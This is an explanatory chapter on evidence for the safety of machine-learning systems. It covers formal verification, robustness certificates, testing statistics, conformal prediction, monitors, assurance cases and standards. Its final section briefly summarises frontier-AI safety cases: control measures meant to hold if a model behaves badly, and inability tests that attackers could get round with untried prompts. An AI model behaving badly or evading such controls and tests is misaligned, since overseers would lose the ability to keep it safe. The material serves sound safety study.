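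## Formal verification of trained networks

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. For a trained network f, a set of inputs X and a property P, the claim is

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P

A verification tool takes a network's weights, a set of inputs and a property that the network should satisfy on that set. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Nobody has to work out what rule the network has learned, so this method avoids the difficulties of explaining a network's internals. Unlike a test, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs.

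### Bounding and splitting

A network small enough to verify on paper has two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

output = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

Here relu(z) means max(0, z). The output is the absolute difference between the inputs, so this network could be the monitor that stops the two-sensor machine when the sensors' readings differ. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

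The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through the network. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and the total is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to output 1 at the same time, although the two differences cannot both be positive.

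Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the total is x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the claim holds.

For any fixed combination of units that are on (their input is positive) and off, the network is linear and easy to analyse. But each additional unit can double the number of combinations. Ten units have up to 1,024, and 300 units have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

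Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z lies between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

output ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the claim without splitting into cases, because the lines preserve the fact that one difference is the negative of the other. But straight lines are not always enough. The expression relu(z) − ½·relu(2z) is always 0, but the best straight-line bounds for z between −1 and 1 give an upper limit of 0.5. Splitting into two cases at z = 0 removes the error.

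Most leading tools combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate a bound for the whole set of inputs. If it is too loose to prove the claim, they split the problem in two and calculate a bound for each part. They can split it by fixing one unit as on in one part and off in the other, or by halving the range of one input. They discard the parts where the bound proves the claim and keep splitting the rest. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units, which often shows that some of them are always on or always off within that part.

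An exact method can settle every problem of this kind, given enough time. An approximate method only calculates bounds, so it may return "unknown" even when the property is true.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and 45 networks totalling less than 3 megabytes could replace it. Each network took five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scored five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each had 300 hidden units in six layers, whereas earlier verification tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

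The researchers extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints. Their version starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some units and repairs these violations one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

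| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
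| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

They proved four more properties, each for a single network. The first property in the table took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits.

One of the two violated properties was itself wrong. Its 35 violations turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The violation of the other property was a real disagreement with the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it.

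### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is an NP-complete problem. This means that anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running the network on it. It also means that a fast method for every such problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single relu unit can evaluate this clause:

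1 − relu(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, so the unit outputs 0 and the result is 1. If none is true, the result is 0. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total can reach n would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

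The theorem concerns the hardest cases. Networks that people actually train may be easier, and competitions give some idea of how much easier.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verification tools every year at VNN-COMP, running them on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks in the main track. The previous year's main track had 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

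The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 92%.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
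| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much the tools have improved since 2017. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves little to analyse. The transformers have only two or three layers, but their attention calculations are harder to bound than ReLU units. The transformer benchmark also excludes problems that a simple bounding method could prove, so the tools can settle a larger share of ordinary problems of this type than 123 of 200.

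Verification tools can have bugs, like any other software. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including the winner, which lost points once. One tool, Act, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it had lost points on ten problems in other benchmarks. The competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

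Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round results, so a deployed network may violate a proved property if an output lies very close to the limit. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking for a proof of a stricter limit, such as 1.4 where the requirement is 1.5.

### Local robustness

Many of the competition's problems concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every input whose features each differ from those of x by at most δ. Katz and colleagues tested this at five inputs of one ACAS Xu network. At one input, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a violation for δ = 0.05. Proofs also took longer for larger distances. At another input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

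Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for such networks, each tested on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A distance of 2/255 means that every colour value can change by up to two of its 255 steps.

| Network and distance | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
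| Wider, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The tool proved robustness on fewer images for the wider network than for the standard one, but the wider network may not be less robust, because the tool left more of its images undecided.

Each of these proofs covers only images very close to one known image. To a person, all the images within 2/255 of a photograph look practically the same. A photograph of the same scene taken from one step to the left is far outside that set. Another benchmark covers camera movements, but only those of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

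Suppose an engineer proves that the two-sensor machine's output stays within 0.2 of 6 whenever both readings are within 0.1 of 3. The proof works for the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), because the output can change by at most 0.1·(|w1| + |w2|), which is 0.2 for all three. The three pairs give different outputs if one sensor breaks and reads 0, but the proof doesn't cover that reading, so it gives no reason to prefer one pair to another.

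Robustness may also be the wrong property to verify. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them can be robust to small changes in pixels, and so can one that gives every image the same label. A robustness proof shows only that the label stays the same near a known image, not that the network uses the features its designers intended.

Verification results for the competition's sentence classifiers also may not apply to real sentences. A larger language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the small classifier receives 30 of them. Each problem asks whether the classifier gives the right label throughout a box that contains a sentence and several rewordings of it. The winner found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a violating point need not correspond to any real sentence. A proof covers a new rewording only if the larger model places it inside the box,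 and nobody has proved that it will.

A proof can cover a whole region of inputs without starting from known ones. The ACAS Xu properties cover regions of possible encounters, and a benchmark for control systems covers every state within fixed limits. The winner settled all 12 problems in that benchmark. These systems have between two and six inputs, each with a physical meaning, so people can describe the relevant region directly, whereas nobody knows how to describe the set of all images that contain a pedestrian.

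### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, but it works for networks of any size and design because it only requires running them. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label as the answer.

Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and suppose that p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning label stays the same for every input within a distance of

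σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The result holds because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and two clouds that mostly overlap produce similar votes. In the worst case, a move of length r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by r/σ, so the label keeps its majority until r reaches the stated distance.

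Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the guarantee relies on sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25, colour values run from 0 to 1, and 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". By Hoeffding's inequality, p is at least 0.971 with 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.971) is about 1.9, so the guaranteed distance is about 0.47. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, each value can change by about two steps in 255.

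The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, so developers have to deploy the vote and run the network many times for each decision. More noise increases the certified distance for a given p, but it also makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p. Like other certificates of local robustness, this one covers only inputs close to a single input.

### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

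General-purpose tools treat a network as a long list of units. Researchers who understand how a network works may be able to write a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. For a model meant to output the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. If the model works by giving the largest number most of its attention and copying it to the output, we could instead prove a minimum accuracy by comparing the attention given to each pair of numbers, which takes 64², or 4,096, comparisons. We would also need to check separately that the model copies each number correctly.

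The researchers found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs. The method also tests the explanation, because a more faithful one leads to a tighter guarantee. This test is stricter than disabling parts of a model and watching its behaviour on a sample of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a general way to judge explanations of a mechanism, and cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

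Extending the method to large models will be difficult. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the remaining differences have no known pattern. A proof must cover the worst possible combination of these differences, so the guarantee weakens as they accumulate through the model. The researchers suggest accepting estimates for typical cases instead, but these would not be proofs. Their models also lacked some standard components of language models.

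### Proof as evidence in an audit

Verification checks the learned function without reconstructing how training produced it, so a proof's validity doesn't depend on the learner's inductive bias, random seed or optimiser. Suppose an auditor of the two-sensor machine wants to verify that the output is 2v when the first sensor reads v and the second reads 0, for every v from 0 to 10. A tool would prove this for the weights (2, 0) and produce a counterexample for (1, 1).

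This partly answers the argument that nobody can audit learned behaviour by explicit reasoning, because a proof can succeed without anyone working out what rule the network learned. But the proof still needs a specification, and the auditor had to think of the broken sensor to write one. For a language model, nobody can yet write "gives no harmful advice" as a condition on numbers. Language models, with billions of parameters, are also far too big for current tools. The largest network in the competition had 138 million.

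A proof applies to one exact set of weights, so engineers have to verify a network again after retraining it, even if they changed only a few training examples. Katz and colleagues, for example, planned to retrain the network that disagreed with the lookup table, which would mean verifying it again.

Proving a property of a network also does not prove that the whole system is safe. The ACAS Xu proofs concern the network's advice, but a collision also depends on how the aircraft respond to it. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with a separate analysis of the situations in which the aircraft cannot collide. Some tools, such as CORA, can analyse a network together with the equations of motion of the vehicle it controls. Such a proof depends on those equations as well as on the network's weights, so an auditor has to check the equations against measurements of the real vehicle.

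## Testing, operating experience and assurance cases

Formal proof is not feasible for most large networks, so the evidence about them comes mainly from testing and operating experience. If a system has a failure rate of p under its conditions of use, the probability that it completes n independent trials under those conditions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n failure-free trials. The limit is about 1% after 300 such trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

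### Very rare failures

Commercial aircraft have to meet a far stricter limit. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of all aircraft of one type. That can mean a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate can be at most about one per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel. Bloomfield and Rushby give a figure of 115,000 years because they require only a billion failure-free hours. With no other information, that gives only even odds of completing the next billion hours without a failure.

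Two papers from 1993 established this limit for conventional software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* showed that statistical methods require impractically large amounts of testing, even for systems that run several separately programmed versions at once. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* reached a similar conclusion.

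The limit also applies to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it is widely accepted that self-driving cars should be at least 100 times safer. To show that by driving, a developer would need about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident, all with the same software. If the developer retrains the network, the earlier miles no longer count directly, because they were driven with a different model.

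### Confidence from before the tests

Aircraft software does get certified, and its safety record is good, because engineers don't rely on tests alone. They also have reasons to think that the software contains no dangerous faults. Let c be their confidence in this before testing, and suppose that a faulty system would fail at a rate of r per hour. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another 10n hours without one is

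[c + (1 − c)·e^(−11rn)] / [c + (1 − c)·e^(−rn)]

Nobody knows r, so the table gives the lowest value of this probability for any r.

| Confidence before testing | Lowest probability of 10n more failure-free hours |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use a more general form of this reasoning, called conservative Bayesian inference, to make testing practical. A new system might need to run for only 100,000 hours in total in its first year, because few copies are in service. With strong prior confidence in the system, 10,000 hours of tests are enough to justify confidence in that first year of operation, and ten copies could complete them in about six weeks. The first year's experience then supports the second year, when more copies are in service.

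In the first row, nearly all the confidence came before testing, from requirements, code and reviews that people could follow. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this shortcut may not work for learned components, because nobody understands them well enough to justify the prior confidence.

### Error rates in a safety calculation

A learned component may not need an error rate of one in a billion if other parts of the system can catch its mistakes. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose including an upper limit on the component's error in the calculation that safety engineers already use for hardware. The resulting hazard probability must stay below a tolerable hazard rate.

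For example, suppose a vehicle meets 10 pedestrians an hour and a hazard arises only if the detector misses one and a backup brake also fails, which it does once in 1,000 times. The hazard rate is then

10 · (probability of a miss) · 0.001

If the tolerable rate is one hazard per 10 million hours, the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 independent test encounters without a miss would support this. (Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15 billion, because it takes no advantage of how rare the errors are.)

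Kaindl and Kramer want to use generalisation bounds in this calculation, but acknowledge that bounds for deep networks still differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude, so a held-out test is the more practical source for the number. They also note a problem with their procedure. If the error limit is too high, developers add difficult cases to the training data and try again, but the data may then no longer match the mix of cases found in use.

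That mix can matter a great deal. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the error of a network N as

Σ [1 if N(x) is wrong, otherwise 0] · Op(x)

where Op(x), the operational profile, is the probability of meeting input x in use. This equals the probability of failure on demand, a standard measure in safety engineering. Suppose a detector is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. If 1% of the test images are foggy, its test error is about 0.15%. If 10% of the images in use are foggy, its error there is 0.59%, about four times as high.

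Bensalem and colleagues think the achievable guarantee has the form "with 95% confidence, the error rate is below 0.1%". A system with an error rate of 0.1% would have only a 37% chance of making 1,000 independent decisions without an error. They consider a guarantee of no failures infeasible because the environment is uncertain, and they say that practical methods for tightly bounding the probability of no failures are missing.

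### The human part of the induction

Spelda and Stritecky point out in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that assuming conditions of use will resemble the test is itself an induction, made by people rather than the model. A model's measured accuracy carries over to a new setting only if this induction is also correct.

Suppose a detector has worked in nine cities, and its developers expect it to work in a tenth because the first nine resembled the training data. They are inferring from observed to unobserved cases, just as the model does from its training images. Learning theory can't justify this inference without circularity, because its theorems assume that old and new cases are suitably related.

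Spelda and Stritecky therefore give up on showing that a method will be reliable and ask only whether it is the best available. They use a procedure by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, which combines the predictions of several methods and gives more weight to those that have succeeded more often. With m methods and n rounds of prediction, its success rate is at most

1.78 · √(ln m / n)

below that of the best method, whatever the environment does. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, this is 8.5 percentage points. However, if all ten methods fail in the tenth city, the combination fails too. The procedure also learns from recorded failures, which a safety engineer wants to prevent. It is a better answer to the philosophical problem than to the practical one.

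Developers can compare the tenth city's weather, road layouts and traffic with those of the other nine before they deploy the detector there. They would still be relying on induction, but a reviewer could see and challenge their reasons.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. It works with any model. Developers take n calibration examples that played no part in training and give each a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. To allow an error rate of α, they sort the scores and use as a threshold the one in position

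(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration photographs and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives a new photograph 55% for "pedestrian", 35% for "cyclist" and 10% for "post", the set is "pedestrian or cyclist", and a car programmed to be cautious can prepare for both.

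The guarantee holds if the new photograph is exchangeable with the calibration photographs, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct label.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If 5% of the photographs were taken at night, the prediction sets could contain the correct label for 94% of daytime photographs and only 14% of night-time ones. Very small error rates also need many calibration examples. With fewer than about 1/α examples, where α is the target error rate, the threshold falls beyond the end of the list and the prediction set has to include every label. An error rate of one in a billion would therefore require about a billion examples.

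Exchangeability is also an assumption about the world, a point for which Spelda and Stritecky cite Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction. In the two-sensor machine with weights (1, 1), every calibration error is zero while both sensors work, so conformal prediction gives a range of zero width. When the second sensor fails and the first reads 3, that range contains only 3, although the correct output is 6.

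### Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs

The monitor that stops the two-sensor machine when the sensor readings differ checks for one known problem. Other run-time monitors check for any unfamiliar input, so that the system can slow down or hand control to a person.

Bensalem and colleagues describe a monitor that records a network's internal features for many past decisions and groups similar ones together. It encloses each group in a box, which is a range of values for each feature. The monitor accepts a new decision if its features fall in a box of correct past decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of wrong ones. If 3,000 fresh, independent cases from one box all turn out to be correct, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate in that box. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine such limits into one for the whole monitored network.

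The size of the boxes affects what the monitor can detect. In the two-sensor machine, suppose the training readings run from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and the sensors always agree. One box around all of them covers every pair of readings between 0 and 10, including (3, 0), so the monitor would miss the broken sensor. Ten smaller boxes along the diagonal, each one unit wide, would exclude (3, 0) but still include (0.9, 0). Even smaller boxes would catch more failures but also reject more good decisions, making the system less useful.

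*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* identifies several weak points in the evidence for monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. Developers can define an unfamiliar input only if they have a good definition of the familiar ones. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so there are few real examples for testing the monitor. It is also hard to show that unfamiliarity causes the model's errors, because models make mistakes on familiar inputs too.

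### An assurance case for a pedestrian detector

An assurance case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. The University of York's guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method for building one. For each stage of development, from safety requirements and data to training, verification and deployment, it lists the evidence to produce and provides a standard pattern of argument. It also requires developers to start from the wider system and its surroundings, because a claim that a detector is safe means little outside that context.

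The argument below follows a similar one in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Its top claim is that a car's detector, in stated traffic conditions, locates pedestrians to within 20 centimetres often enough to meet an agreed failure rate. Five other claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs and the safety requirements are defined well enough | Standard lists of objects and conditions, known difficult situations, observations of traffic | Weakest link: nobody can fully define a pedestrian or list everything that matters in traffic |
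| The training and test data are sufficient | Analysis of coverage, checks on the labels | Developers can measure coverage only against the definition of the inputs |
| The design suits the task and limits the effect of errors | Results from similar systems, plausibility checks, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Real unfamiliar inputs are rare and hard to define |
| The trained model meets its requirements | Tests, and formal proofs for small regions of inputs | The results may not extend to other inputs |
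| The developers will deal with problems that appear in use | Monitoring, incident records, procedures for restricting or withdrawing the system | Somebody has to notice the problem first |

The definition of the inputs is the weakest part of the argument because the other evidence depends on it. Suppose the developers' list of ways a pedestrian can appear leaves out people in wheelchairs. The test images match the list, so the coverage analysis finds no gap, and the detector passes 300,000 test encounters without a miss. These results could all be accurate even if the detector missed every person in a wheelchair.

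The paper recommends making the problem easier before trying to strengthen the assurance argument. Developers can require the detector to find every obstacle, human or not, so that they don't have to define a pedestrian. They can also restrict the car to simpler surroundings and relax the restrictions as evidence from use accumulates. If that evidence contradicts an assumption, they have to restrict or withdraw the car until they have repaired the argument.

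Claims about single images may also leave out how the system combines results from successive images. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never worked out where she was heading. A correct claim about the detector's average accuracy would not have covered that failure.

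### Explanations as evidence

Explanations of a model's behaviour can also go into an assurance case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) describes an example using a network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The researchers chose the network over logistic regression because it had a higher AUC (0.92 against 0.83), and used explanations to make up for its opacity.

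| Claim | Explanation offered as evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice of training data respects the safety requirement | Patients who later needed the ventilator again were among the examples that most harmed one prediction, so the researchers left such patients out |
| The model relies on clinically valid factors | The highest-scoring features, such as the level of sedation and the oxygen supply, matched published checklists, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero |
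| The model is robust | For one patient, a search program had to change at least five of the 25 features to reverse the prediction |

The evidence for the second claim would have revealed a model that relied mainly on ethnicity. It would be less likely to reveal an error like the one in the pneumonia model, where asthma lowered the predicted risk. Clinicians would expect asthma to be important, so a ranking of features by importance would look right to them even though the effect had the wrong sign.

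The evidence for robustness is weaker. The search found changes to five features that reverse the prediction, but it did not rule out a smaller change that would do the same. Only a formal proof or an exhaustive search could rule that out. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

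### Understanding a component or not depending on it

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that engineers need a near-complete understanding of any component that safety depends on. They consider this infeasible for learned components, so they prefer designs in which a simpler, fully checked component, called a guard, can override the learned one.

This works well when the guard can measure what it needs without machine learning. If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, ordinary navigation and guidance systems can check its position and turn it back. The assurance case then needs almost no claims about the network that flies the aircraft. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle on rails instead of on a shared road.

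On a shared road, the guard has to locate other people and vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. A simple emergency brake is easier to check, but it doesn't cover every danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions.

A second learned system with different sensors or training data can help, but engineers can't just multiply the two failure rates. Suppose each system fails on one input in 10,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 100 million. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from scenes that make both fail, they fail together on about one input in 100,000, a thousand times as often. No feasible amount of testing can confirm independence at such low rates.

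Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest using several layers, as nuclear plants do. In a plant, a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a fully checked system can shut it down. In a car, a second learned system could prevent most dangerous situations, so that a crude but well-understood emergency brake would seldom have to act. Full assurance would still require the brake to handle every remaining danger.

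### Standards and frontier AI

Standards bodies are still working out what evidence to require. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the British engineering institution IET, states that learned components do not fit conventional safety practice and need alternative safety arguments, on which there is no consensus yet. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or specification is inadequate.

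The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second edition of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act with little or no human supervision. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four main arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent one, the model can be trusted not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from control measures resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's use of guards, because it is meant to hold even if the model behaves badly. The argument from trustworthiness needs the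 kind of understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible.

The argument from inability relies largely on tests, and the 3/n rule applies to them too. If testers try 300 times to get a model to complete a dangerous task and never succeed, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 1% per attempt. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. The limit also assumes that attackers' prompts come from the same source as the testers' prompts, but attackers would look for prompts that the testers had not tried.
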